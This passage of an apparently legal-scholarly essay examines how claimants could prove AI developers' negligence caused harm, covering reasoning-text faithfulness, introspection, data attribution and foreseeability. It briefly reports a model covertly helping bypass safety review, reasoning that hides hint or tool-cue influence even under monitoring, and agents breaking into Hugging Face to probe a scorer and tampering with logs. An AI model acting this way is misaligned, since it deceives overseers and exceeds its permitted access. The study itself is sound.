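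That rule has the same form as the triage rule. Suppose the triage network in fact looks at age only if the patient did not walk in. It would give every patient the same mark as before, but the causes would differ:

| How the network works | Cause of this patient's mark | SHAP shares against an older patient who did not walk in |
|---|---|---|
| Either fact is enough | The two facts together | 1/2 each |
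| It checks age only for patients who did not walk in | Walking in | 1/2 each |
| Both facts are necessary | Each fact separately | 1/2 each |

Nobody could tell the networks in the first two rows apart by their outputs. An expert would have to look inside them, and Méloux and colleagues found that many incompatible accounts of a network's inner workings can pass the same tests. SHAP can't distinguish between any of the three rows.

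Halpern accepts that two reasonable models can give opposite verdicts and that there may be no single right model. He regards this as an advantage, because people then have to argue openly about which model better represents the world, as they already do in court. This reply is convincing for the events of an incident, because a judge can understand a dispute about whether the model should include the shortage of doctors, and can hear evidence on it. The reply is much less convincing for steps inside a network, because the judge would be choosing between two diagrams when witnesses may have no evidence that favors either one.

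Adding intermediate steps also can't change a but-for verdict, which weakens the objection. If correcting the developer's breach would have prevented the injury, the breach is a cause no matter how many steps an expert puts between the two. The choice of steps does matter when several causes were each enough to produce the injury, or when one took effect before another could.

Leaving out a variable is a greater danger. Halpern points out that a model with no variable for smoking can never identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer. Similarly, if the developer's expert starts the triage model with an already trained network, no calculation can identify the missing patients as a cause. The claimant's expert would have to add the training data to the model, along with an equation for the network that better data would have produced.

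## Can a language model's own account of its reasons be evidence?

Attributions and causal models require an expert to work them out, but a language model can produce an explanation in ordinary sentences. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and nearly all will give reasons if asked. These texts cost almost nothing to produce and are often recorded before anyone makes a claim, so they are likely to be the first explanation a court sees.

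Suppose the hospital in the triage example had used a language model instead of its small network. The model reads the receptionist's notes and writes a mark. Three texts could reach the court:

- The conversation log is the record of what people and other software sent to the model and what it sent back.
- The reasoning text, often called a chain of thought, is what the model wrote before it gave the mark. Some systems hide it from users.
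- An explanation on request is the model's answer when someone asks afterwards why it marked the patient "not urgent".

### What a log proves

A complete and genuine log proves what the model told the user and when, much as a copy of a letter would. In the triage case, it could show whether the nurse saw only "not urgent" or also a warning that the notes contained too little information to judge.

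Lawyers already use such logs. TechSpot reports that a Washington Post review found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years. The real number is probably higher because much of the evidence in lawsuits never becomes public. According to Tyson & Mendes' *From Novelty to Evidence*, American courts typically apply their ordinary relevance rules to these conversations.

The log alone can't prove what effect the words had, because it can't show what the user would have done without them. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, alleges that ChatGPT was responsible for his death, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI relies on the same chat history to deny this, and points out that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

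The user's copy may also leave out important instructions. A deployer usually gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't see. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, investigated why a model had helped an employee covertly bypass safety review and legal oversight, and traced this to an instruction in the system prompt to be "direct, honest, and bold".

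If a hospital or developer wrote a line like that in the system prompt, writing it was a defendant's conduct. An expert can delete the line, run the model again and see whether the output changes, which comes close to the but-for test for that link in the causal chain. This is possible only if somebody kept the system prompt. As ComplexDiscovery notes, record-keeping policies determine years in advance which questions people can answer from the records.

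### Testing written reasoning with a planted hint

The reasoning text looks more useful than the log because it seems to give the cause of the output. Researchers test its faithfulness by creating a cause that they know about. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 498 multiple-choice questions and 12 models whose weights are public:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, but add a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
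3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

The first three steps are a but-for test on the hint, so the researcher knows the hint made a difference, whatever reasons the model wrote down.

Anthropic researchers had used the same method in 2025 on two models. Young's results look much better:

| Year of test | Model | Hint-driven answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint |
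|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% |
| 2026 | Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest of the 12 | 39.7% |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest of the 12 | 89.9% |

This does not show that honesty doubled in a year. DeepSeek-R1 appears in both tests, and Young gives three likely reasons for its higher score: the 2026 hints were more explicit, the company may have updated the model, and the judge that scored the reasoning used a broader definition of acknowledgment. The choice of judge matters a good deal, since across all 12 models one scoring method gave 69.7% and another gave 82.6% for the same responses.

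How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged hints from a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but hints that they had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time. Model size had no strong effect.

A court that sees only the final answer will miss most of these acknowledgments. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched 10,506 responses in which a model followed a hint for words related to that hint. The words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 55.4% of responses, and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, used such words in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. A keyword is weak evidence of acknowledgment, since a word like "source" can appear for other reasons, but a claimant should ask for the reasoning text as well as the answer.

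### Information that arrives through a tool

In those tests, the hint was in the user's message. Many systems now get much of their information in other ways, such as by searching emails or opening a patient's record. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the source of a cue makes a difference. They gave 15 models, the largest with 1.6 trillion weights, questions on which people disagree, along with a cue to the user's own views. The cue appeared, with identical wording, either in the user's message or in a tool's output. The cue was either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

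They then took the answers that followed the user's preference and counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than whether it mentions the cue. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool or when they had to infer it than when it was in the user's message. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models to state how each source had shaped the answer did not reliably remove the problem, nor did warning them that someone would monitor their reasoning.

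A hospital's model would probably get the patient's record through a tool, so its reasoning might be least complete about the facts that a claimant needs to know.

Gema and colleagues also had another language model read the transcripts to detect tailored answers. Given one tailored and one untailored response, it would score the tailored one higher a little over 70% of the time. Adding the reasoning text to the question and answer improved this by at most two percentage points. An expert may therefore learn little from the reasoning beyond what the inputs and the answer already show.

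### When the reasoning does drive the answer

The hint tests mostly catch omissions, but a model's written reasoning can also give a reason that mattered less than something else. Karvonen and colleagues asked a model to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, the model picked it in all 30 runs. Its reasoning was that the show had been a big hit, and it didn't mention the order of the list. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model picked it in 4 of 30 runs.

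*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes, in a review of earlier work, that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. On other tasks, a model may keep writing long after its answer is fixed. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that a simple program, reading the model's activations before any reasoning was written, predicted whether the model would use a hint as accurately as a language model that read the whole reasoning text. A model hardly needs written reasoning to apply a rule about two facts, so its stated reasoning in the triage case is less likely to be faithful.

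An expert can test whether a particular step in a model's written reasoning affected its output. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses a method in which researchers insert an error into the reasoning and let the model continue from there. In the triage case, the expert could change "under 40" to "over 70" in the reasoning, leave the receptionist's notes alone, and see whether the mark changes. If the mark changes, the written step was part of the process that led to it. If it doesn't, the sentence about age may have had no effect, although age could still have influenced the mark by another route.

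Language models often give different answers to the same input, so the expert should repeat each test. If the model marks the patient urgent in 26 of 30 runs after the expert corrects the input, the defendant's error probably changed the mark. The model's reasoning text, like an attribution, may suggest what to test, but the evidence comes from the reruns.

### Asking the model afterwards

An explanation that a model gives on request is even weaker evidence, at least when something unusual influenced the output. Karvonen and colleagues asked models to explain answers that a user's stated opinion had changed. Two models each attributed the answer to the opinion in at most 1% of these cases. When a hint planted in an exam question had changed the answer, the two models attributed the answer to the hint in 9% and 38% of cases.

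Training the larger model on the results of such investigations raised its figures to 61% and 70%. But its explanations also attributed the answer to the opinion or hint in about 30% of the cases where it would have given the same answer without it. A court should therefore not prefer the trained model's explanations, though a claimant's lawyer might.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 models short descriptions, including some of patients with possible heart disease or diabetes, and asked for a prediction and an explanation. A second model then guessed what the first would predict from a similar description. Seeing the explanation eliminated between 11% and 37% of the second model's errors, depending on which model had written it. So these explanations do contain information about how a model decides.

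Averages are less reassuring to someone who needs a particular explanation to be right. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five guessing models to the wrong answer. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

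Karvonen and colleagues, by contrast, found that explanations from untrained models did not help predict behaviour. They suggest the results differ because they studied unexpected behaviour in open-ended conversations, while Mayne and colleagues used tidy tables of facts. Lawsuits usually begin with an unexpected mistake, so the less favourable result is probably the better guide.

By the time of a trial, the developer may have replaced the model. An explanation would then come from a different network that had been given only the transcript.

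### Can a model observe its own workings?

A witness can testify about what they saw. A model's explanation of its answer would deserve similar weight if it were based on some form of access to the process that produced the answer, rather than on what sounds plausible.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used the method described in the previous section to test whether models can detect changes to their own activations. He recorded the activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added them to the model's activations in another conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that other details in the models' answers may be invented.

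Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that even the successes show introspection. They added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any change to its activations. Four models with public weights still often reported an injection, so the models may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models. However, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed hidden activations while keeping the visible text the same, and found evidence that the models' reports depended on the internal change.

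The newest result, from November 2026, suggests that both sides may be studying a fairly easy task. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. It was right 89.6% of the time in the best setting and 37.7% in another. But a very simple classifier that read the activations was right 99.1% of the time. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the classifier was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The disturbance leaves a trace that is easy to find, so finding it doesn't require general access to the model's computation. A model that passed this test might still be unable to report why it marked a patient "not urgent".

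People's accounts of their own reasons are also unreliable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes classic experiments from 1977 in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. Courts still consider such accounts, partly because they sometimes need to determine what a person believed or intended. A person's own account is evidence of that even if they are wrong about what caused their behaviour.

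### Whose state of mind?

A model's reasoning text can't serve that purpose in a claim against a developer or a hospital. Kildeev (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning and the Crisis of Legal Liability*, describes it as reasoning-like structure without a reasoning subject, and argues that traditional theories of liability assume a thinking subject. Kildeev sees this as a crisis, but the difficulty seems smaller for negligence, because the claimant has to prove that a person or company was careless and need not prove anything about the model's mind.

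Suppose the triage model had written that young patients can usually wait. If tests confirmed that its mark depended on this step, the statement would be evidence of a property of the system, and perhaps of a defect. It would not be evidence that anyone at the developer believed the statement, or even knew the model would write it. Similarly, if Bathaee's trading program had written out a plan to manipulate the market, the plan would not show that the program's owner had the intent that securities law requires.

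Investigators can still use such texts to work out what a system was trying to do. In August 2026, staff from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, read the records of OpenAI's agents to infer why the agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the motive they reconstructed was to understand how a test's scorer worked. But it also reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents had tried to tamper with logs. A reconstructed motive may help to predict what the agents will do next, but it is not OpenAI's motive.

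A model's written reasoning can be evidence of what a person knew if that person read it. If hospital staff had reviewed earlier logs and seen the model repeatedly write that young patients can wait, the claimant could use those logs to prove what the staff knew before this patient arrived. The written reasoning would not have to be faithful for that purpose.

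## Can an output be traced to what the developer did?

An expert who has the developer's training data and code can test this link directly. The expert corrects the breach, trains the network again and runs the patient's record through the result. For the triage example the experiment would go like this:

1. Train several networks on the original data, with the developer's settings but different random starting weights, and check that they mark the patient "not urgent" as the real one did.
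2. Add the young walk-in patients that a careful developer would have included, and change nothing else.
3. Train the same number of networks on the corrected data.
4. Run the patient's record through all of them and count the marks.

The second step leaves the most room for argument, because somebody has to decide how many patients to add, from which hospitals, and whose judgment of their urgency to use. A claimant's expert who added 10,000 young walk-in patients, all labelled urgent, would get the mark they wanted nearly every time. So before the experiment can show anything about causation, the court has to decide roughly what data a careful developer would have collected.

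### A missing guard is easier to test

Suppose the claimant argues instead that a careful developer would have added a check that sends any patient unlike those in the training data to a nurse. The expert leaves the network unchanged, adds the check and runs the patient's record once. The training data contained no young walk-in patients, so the check sends this one to a nurse. Nobody has to retrain the network or argue about which records to add.

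A missing warning is just as easy to add, though the court must still decide whether the nurse would have acted on it. Hindsight is a danger with both, because an expert who already knows about the patient can always write a filter that catches that patient. The filter must be one that a careful developer would have written beforehand.

### From training runs to a probability

Suppose all ten networks trained on the original data mark the patient "not urgent", and nine of the ten trained on the corrected data mark the patient "urgent". Suppose also that doctors would have treated the patient in time in 80% of cases if the mark were "urgent", and that timely treatment prevents the injury in 70% of cases.

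0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504

The claimant barely meets the civil standard. If only eight of the ten networks output "urgent", the product is 0.448 and the claim fails. For the missing filter, if the nurse would have marked the patient urgent 95% of the time, the product is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.532. The claimant might therefore do better to complain about the filter than about the data.

The three steps don't have to be independent of one another, but each figure has to describe cases in which the earlier steps went well. That is harder to satisfy than it looks:

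- The 80% must hold with the corrected network in use. That network would mark other young walk-in patients urgent too, so the urgent queue would be longer and doctors might reach fewer people in time.
- The 70% must be the share of injuries that treatment prevents, not the share of treated patients who escape injury. If 70% of treated patients escape but 40% of untreated ones do as well, treatment prevents only 30 of every 60 injuries. The product falls to 0.36.
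- All the figures must fit this patient on this day, and hospital averages may not.

Ten runs is also a very small sample. With these medical figures the claimant needs a true success rate above 0.893, and nine out of ten is weak evidence of that. Laplace's rule, a standard correction for small samples, gives a 10/12 chance that the next network would output "urgent". That lowers the overall probability to 0.467, and the claim fails. If the observed rate stayed at 90%, the expert would need almost 7,000 runs to be 95% confident that the true rate was above 0.893. The civil standard doesn't require that much confidence, but a case this close shouldn't be decided by the result of one network out of ten.

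Instead of multiplying the probabilities, a court might decide each step separately and treat any step that is more likely than not as certain. The claimant would then win with either eight or nine networks. Scholars of evidence call this the conjunction problem. Multiplying seems right to me here because the three steps together answer the single question of whether proper care would have prevented the injury.

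### Is a frequency the probability that the law means?

The same data and settings can produce noticeably different networks. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) reports that researchers trained a behaviour into a model three times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. The strength of the behaviour was 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats training as drawing one network at random from all those the data could have produced. In one of its examples, removing a single data point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between training runs. Similarly, patients missing from the training data could make a triage network erratic rather than consistently wrong.

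Counting fresh runs can mislead if the expert skips the first step of the experiment, which is to retrain on the original data. Suppose nine in ten networks trained on the corrected data say "urgent", but so do nine in ten trained on the original data. The omission then made no difference to the error rate, and the developer was unlucky. An expert who reported only the 90% figure for the corrected data would be blaming the omission for an error that was due to bad luck.

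The original error rate matters in less extreme cases too. If five of ten original networks misclassify the patient and only one of ten corrected networks does, better data removes four of every five errors, assuming it never creates new ones. The first factor in the calculation becomes 0.8 and the result is 0.448, so the claim fails even though nine of ten corrected networks still output "urgent".

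*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) distinguishes between how a newly trained network would behave on different data and how this specific network would have behaved if its data had been different. For the second question, the paper holds the starting weights and the order of the data fixed, so there is only one possible answer. The second question is closer to the but-for test, since the developer's random seed was not part of the breach.

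It still doesn't remove the randomness from the triage case. The missing patients never had a place in the order of the data, and no fact determines where they would have gone. The best available evidence is probably a frequency over many plausible orders. That frequency should exclude networks that the developer would never have released. If a careful developer would have tested for young walk-in patients and discarded the one bad network in ten, the first factor is 1 and the product is 0.56.

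*Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) discusses a much stricter rule. On one interpretation of American malpractice law, a provider is liable only if different conduct was certain, at the time of treatment, to avoid the outcome. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the preponderance standard. If courts applied it to developers, hardly any claim based on training runs could succeed.

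### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions are a cheaper way to estimate what would have happened with different data. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the basic formula for the influence of a training example z on an output q:

I(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

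- g(z) is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that gives how fast the error on the training example rises as that weight rises.
- g(q) is the same list for the output under investigation.
- H, the Hessian, describes how the average training error curves around the final weights.

H⁻¹g(z), divided by the number of training examples, estimates how far the weights would move if z were removed. Multiplying this by g(q) gives the effect of that movement on the output. If q is the patient's record with the answer "not urgent", a large positive influence means that the network would have given that answer a lower probability without z.

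The formula assumes that training found the weights with the lowest possible error, which it rarely does, and that the change to the data is small. It is even less reliable when the claim is that patients were missing from the data. An expert can reverse the sign to estimate the effect of adding a record, but has to find the record first, and adding thousands of patients breaks the assumption that the change is small.

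Researchers check such estimates by retraining the model. For example, they remove a random 1% of the training data, predict how the error on a chosen output will change, then retrain and measure the actual change. After repeating this with many random subsets, they calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes, where 1 means the predicted ranking is perfect and 0 means it is no better than chance.

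On this test, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, scored 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for additional training of Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights. Earlier methods scored about 0.25 for the image classifier and did no better than guessing for Gemma-2B. MAGIC tracks the effect of each example through every step of training, while the basic formula is applied only at the end of training. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the researchers removed more of the training data, up to 20% of it.

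A court would need more than a perfect score, which means only that the method ranks the changes in error correctly. Every one of the retrained networks might still output "not urgent". For a single output, MAGIC also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once. An injured patient has only one output to explain, so ten actual retrainings may be worth the extra money. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to study many outputs at once with less computation, tested only on small models.

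### Results on language models

MAGIC's success doesn't carry over to long training runs. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied it to small language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. The correlation between its predictions and the results of retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22 over a full run of about 30,000 steps, compared with 0.86 to 0.99 over 100-step windows in a larger model. The method may therefore work much better for a contractor's brief final round of training than for a model's whole training history.

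Lee and colleagues also found that the ranking of individual blocks of text hardly carried over to a run with a different seed, while patterns for whole categories of data did. They then deleted one category at a time and retrained the model with three seeds for each deletion. Without worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they deleted the same amount of data at random. Without code traces, it solved 139. An expert could run this kind of experiment on the triage network. It suits the claim well because the developer left out a category of patients rather than a single record.

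Sindlinger and colleagues checked whether influence functions pick out the right data. They trained language models with and without the sentences that taught a grammatical pattern or a fact, then looked at the ten sentences each method ranked as most influential. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of those sentences contained it. For facts, at most 35% mentioned both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France, and many of the others mentioned only one. The researchers warn that such mistakes could lead to "unwarranted blame".

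Developers can cite the same experiments to dispute causation, because removing the sentences that supported a fact often did not remove the fact from the model. Accuracy on facts that Wikipedia covered well fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so models had apparently learned many of the answers from other text. A claimant who finds the offending documents still has to show that the model would have behaved differently without them.

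Even finding the responsible documents is harder when many of them state the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught invented facts to a model with four billion weights, so they knew which documents were responsible. A leading method called TRAK found about 90% of these documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each appeared in 50. Simple word matching did well throughout. Two changes to the calculation raised the share of documents that several methods found by 35 to 72 percentage points, so some of these failures may be fixable.

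For now, though, the result depends heavily on the method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and found little agreement between those that rely on different kinds of information, such as gradients and shared words. As with feature attributions, each side's expert could pick the method that favors that side.

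There is less evidence on larger models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that researchers have used influence functions on a model with 52 billion weights. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a test on models with 7 and 35 billion weights in which the documents that supported a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30 to 55% of cases. Yu and colleagues say that retraining large models to check such estimates takes too much computation to be practical. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that several recent studies of language models found only a weak match between the estimates and the real effects of changing the data. I would treat a list of influential documents as a lead for the claimant's expert to follow up, not as proof of causation.

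### Cost and lost versions

Retraining is cheap for small networks. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that repeating all their reported experiments, with dozens of models and attribution runs, would take about 730 hours on a single specialised processor. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is about $2,200, which would be easily affordable in a serious injury claim. Retraining a large language model would cost far more, unless the breach occurred in a late stage of training that the expert can repeat from a saved copy.

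The expert also needs the version of the network that was involved in the injury. If the developer has since updated the network, an experiment on the current version tests a different product. If the developer has withdrawn it and kept nothing, the expert can't confirm that a rebuilt network makes the original mistake. Whether a court can make a developer hand over what it did keep is a separate problem.

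### Several firms

Suppose one company built a general medical model, a contractor trained it further for triage, and both left out young walk-in patients. The expert can correct the two breaches separately and together:

| Data the expert corrects | Networks out of ten that say "urgent" |
|---|---|
| Neither firm's | 0 |
| The first company's only | 1 |
| The contractor's only | 3 |
| Both firms' | 9 |

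Correcting either breach alone would probably not have changed the mark, so neither is a but-for cause. As with the two fires, a court that accepted the NESS test could hold both firms responsible. The second row is low because later training can erase what a network learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. This effect gives the first company a good argument if its own data was sound, but it is weak support for blaming everything on the contractor.

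*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of each stage of development without retraining. For networks trained in three stages on chest X-rays, the estimates for each stage, in order, had correlations of 0.93, 0.98 and 0.74 with the results of actually skipping that stage. For photographs of faces, the correlations were 0.55, 0.70 and 0.84. The paper also proves that the possible error grows exponentially with the amount of training that follows a stage, so in theory the earliest firm's contribution is the hardest to estimate. On the X-rays, however, the last stage had the lowest correlation.

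The method needs a record of how the weights changed during training, which firms may not have kept. It also makes the wrong comparison for negligence, because Zhang and colleagues remove a whole training stage instead of correcting the data used in it.

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) examines what an expert could prove in three hypothetical accidents if the defendant handed over its documents, data and logs. In one, a street-cleaning robot hits a baby stroller parked in front of an advertisement with similar colours. The logs might show that the sensors worked and that the stroller was not on the list of detected objects, but several explanations would remain possible. The supplier of the vision software might have raised the confidence level required to register an obstacle, or failed to send out a fix. The operator might have failed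 to install a fix, the supervisor might not have been watching, or vandals might have put stickers on the advertisement to confuse the robot. The stroller might even have rolled into the robot's path.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues conclude that a clear causal link may be impossible to prove and that lawmakers should ease the victim's burden of proof. The European Commission proposed to do this in the same year by introducing a presumption of the causal link. The researchers also expect the defendant to show that the same robot would have stopped in slightly different light. That seems a poor defence on causation, since the court considers what would have happened in the same light without the breach.

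Their conclusion is too pessimistic for some of the causes they list. If the logs include the camera images, an expert can restore the old confidence level and replay the approach to the stroller. If the robot then detects the stroller in time to stop, that would be good evidence that the update caused the collision. If it still misses the stroller, the claimant may have to blame the training of the vision network, which would require the supplier's data and a new set of training runs.

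## Can an explanation show that the harm was foreseeable?

A claimant who proves that better data would have prevented the injury has proved factual cause, but must also prove proximate cause, a requirement that excludes harm too remote from the breach. Courts mostly ask whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen harm of this kind. They don't require foresight of how serious the harm would be, and they seldom require foresight of exactly how it would happen.

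A lot then depends on what counts as a kind of harm, and judges have never settled that. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's charterers carelessly let oil spill into Sydney Harbour, and hot metal from welding set it alight. The Privy Council treated fire as a different kind of harm from the foreseeable fouling of the wharf. The wharf's owner lost because nobody could reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water.

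In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, a lamp fell in, and an explosion burned a boy. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, so he won. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, a cover fell into a vat of very hot liquid. A chemical reaction that nobody then knew about made the liquid erupt, and it burned a worker. Burns from a splash were foreseeable, yet he lost. The two results are inconsistent if the kind of harm is described the same way in both cases, because the worker should have won if it was "burns" and the boy should have lost if it was "an explosion".

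American courts use foreseeability too, but the third Restatement of Torts recommends a scope-of-risk test instead. Under that test, a defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. Someone who hands a loaded gun to a child is careless because the child might shoot somebody. If the child drops the gun and breaks a friend's toe, the broken toe is outside that risk.

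Suppose the wrong mark keeps the triage patient in the waiting room, where part of the ceiling collapses and injures them. With a correct mark the patient would have been somewhere else, so the developer's omission is a but-for cause of the injury. It isn't a proximate cause, because a ceiling collapse is not one of the risks that better training data is meant to reduce.

An explanation of the network adds nothing there, but it could matter when retraining gives a misleading result. Suppose a larger triage network, with hundreds of inputs, makes an error that injures a 70-year-old patient who came by ambulance. Training the network with the missing records of young walk-in patients would have prevented the error, but only because those records happened to change how the network uses blood pressure. The omission passes the but-for test, but it was careless because of the risk to young walk-in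 patients. If the developer's expert can show by changing activations that the error had nothing to do with age or manner of arrival, the developer has a good argument that the injury falls outside that risk.

### How closely to describe the error

The triage patient's injury fits several descriptions:

| Description | Could the developer have foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| A wrong mark delays a patient's treatment | Yes, this is the obvious danger of any triage system |
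| The network makes mistakes about a group of patients missing from its data | Yes, this is a familiar weakness of trained networks |
| The network marks young walk-in patients "not urgent" because either fact is enough | Probably only after testing |
| The network gives this patient the wrong mark on this day | No |

All four are true. Bathaee argues that an unpredictable network defeats foreseeability. That argument works only if the law uses something like the last of the four, and *Hughes* shows that it often doesn't.

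If the developer's tests show that the network misses 2% of urgent patients, and the hospital sees 5,000 urgent patients a year, the developer should expect the network to miss about 100 of them a year, even without knowing which ones. Even an error that affects one patient in a million has about an 86% chance of happening at least once among two million patients. That makes the harm foreseeable, but it doesn't necessarily mean the developer was careless, because reasonable care may leave some errors in place.

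A detailed explanation can lead a court to describe what happened more narrowly. Suppose an expert finds that the larger network's mistake required a blood test in old units, an arrival just after midnight and a blank postcode. The developer will say that nobody could have anticipated this combination. The claimant will use the same finding to say that the network failed on an incomplete, badly formatted record, which anyone who sells software to hospitals should expect. The explanation supports both descriptions and doesn't determine which is right.

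The scope-of-risk test partly solves this problem, because the breach that the claimant alleges determines the relevant risk. If the developer carelessly failed to test the network on incomplete records, the relevant kind of harm is a wrong mark caused by an incomplete record. The explanation must then show whether this error is of that kind. A vague allegation, such as "inadequate testing", leaves the developer more room to dispute how the harm should be described.

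Courts judge foreseeability by what people knew or should have known before the injury. An expert explains the network's output after the injury, and a mistake can look obvious once someone has traced it. Test results, earlier complaints and published research are usually better evidence of what a developer could have foreseen.

An explanation can connect older documents, such as complaints, to the injury. Suppose the hospital had complained three times about wrong marks for young patients. If the same internal calculation produced those marks and the one in this case, the complaints gave the developer notice of the problem. But if the earlier marks came from a faulty thermometer, the developer can argue that the complaints concerned a different problem. The explanation has to be faithful to how the network produced the marks, because a plausible but wrong account could make unrelated incidents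 look alike.

### When somebody else acts in between

Another person's act often comes between the breach and the injury. That act breaks the chain of causation if a court treats it as the real legal cause. A foreseeable act usually doesn't break the chain, especially if the defendant had a duty to guard against it.

In the triage example, a nurse who trusts the mark probably doesn't break the chain of causation, because the developer sold the network for nurses to rely on. The developer has a better argument that the chain was broken if the nurse saw that the patient could hardly breathe and did nothing. What the nurse saw and knew matters much more here than why the network gave the mark.

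Victims can also contribute to their own injuries. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999), a prisoner whom the police knew to be a suicide risk killed himself in his cell. The House of Lords held that his act did not break the chain of causation, because the police had a duty to prevent exactly that, but it halved the damages for contributory negligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce sees no reason why contributory negligence can't apply to AI. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the Taskforce's examples, which include a user who ignores a system's warnings or fails to step in when errors first appear. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that the Taskforce thinks courts are less likely to blame a non-commercial user than a commercial one.

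The Taskforce is more protective of developers when a third party deliberately misuses a system. It considers a developer or deployer unlikely to be liable unless the AI was obviously dangerous, or the defendant could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for liability to arise. According to Whittaker's summary of the statement, the developer of a narrow application is, for similar reasons, more exposed to liability than the developer of a general-purpose model, who is usually unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable uses.

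### Does the AI's own act break the chain?

An AI system's own actions do not transfer responsibility from its developer to anyone else. A developer might argue that the system was the intervening actor, and the argument has some appeal when an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, gets around a restriction the developer imposed. A court might well treat the same choice by a human employee of another firm as a new cause. But an agent has no legal personality, and its developer built it to act without step-by-step instructions.

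The Taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from a system's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much would depend on the system's capabilities and limitations, its level of autonomy, and how closely people supervised it or should have.

The phrase "of the kind in question" doesn't settle how the harm should be described. But the Taskforce can't mean that an unpredictable output is enough for a defence. According to Enyo Law, the Taskforce defines AI by its autonomy, a term that covers an unpredictable relationship between input and output. If unpredictability made every harm unforeseeable, hardly any developer would be liable, which is the opposite of the Taskforce's conclusion. The Law Gazette reports that the Taskforce does accept that "liability gaps" may appear where claimants have to prove causation for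 the decisions of autonomous systems.

California has addressed part of this question by statute. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused" the harm. Assembly Bill 316, which created this rule, became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026.

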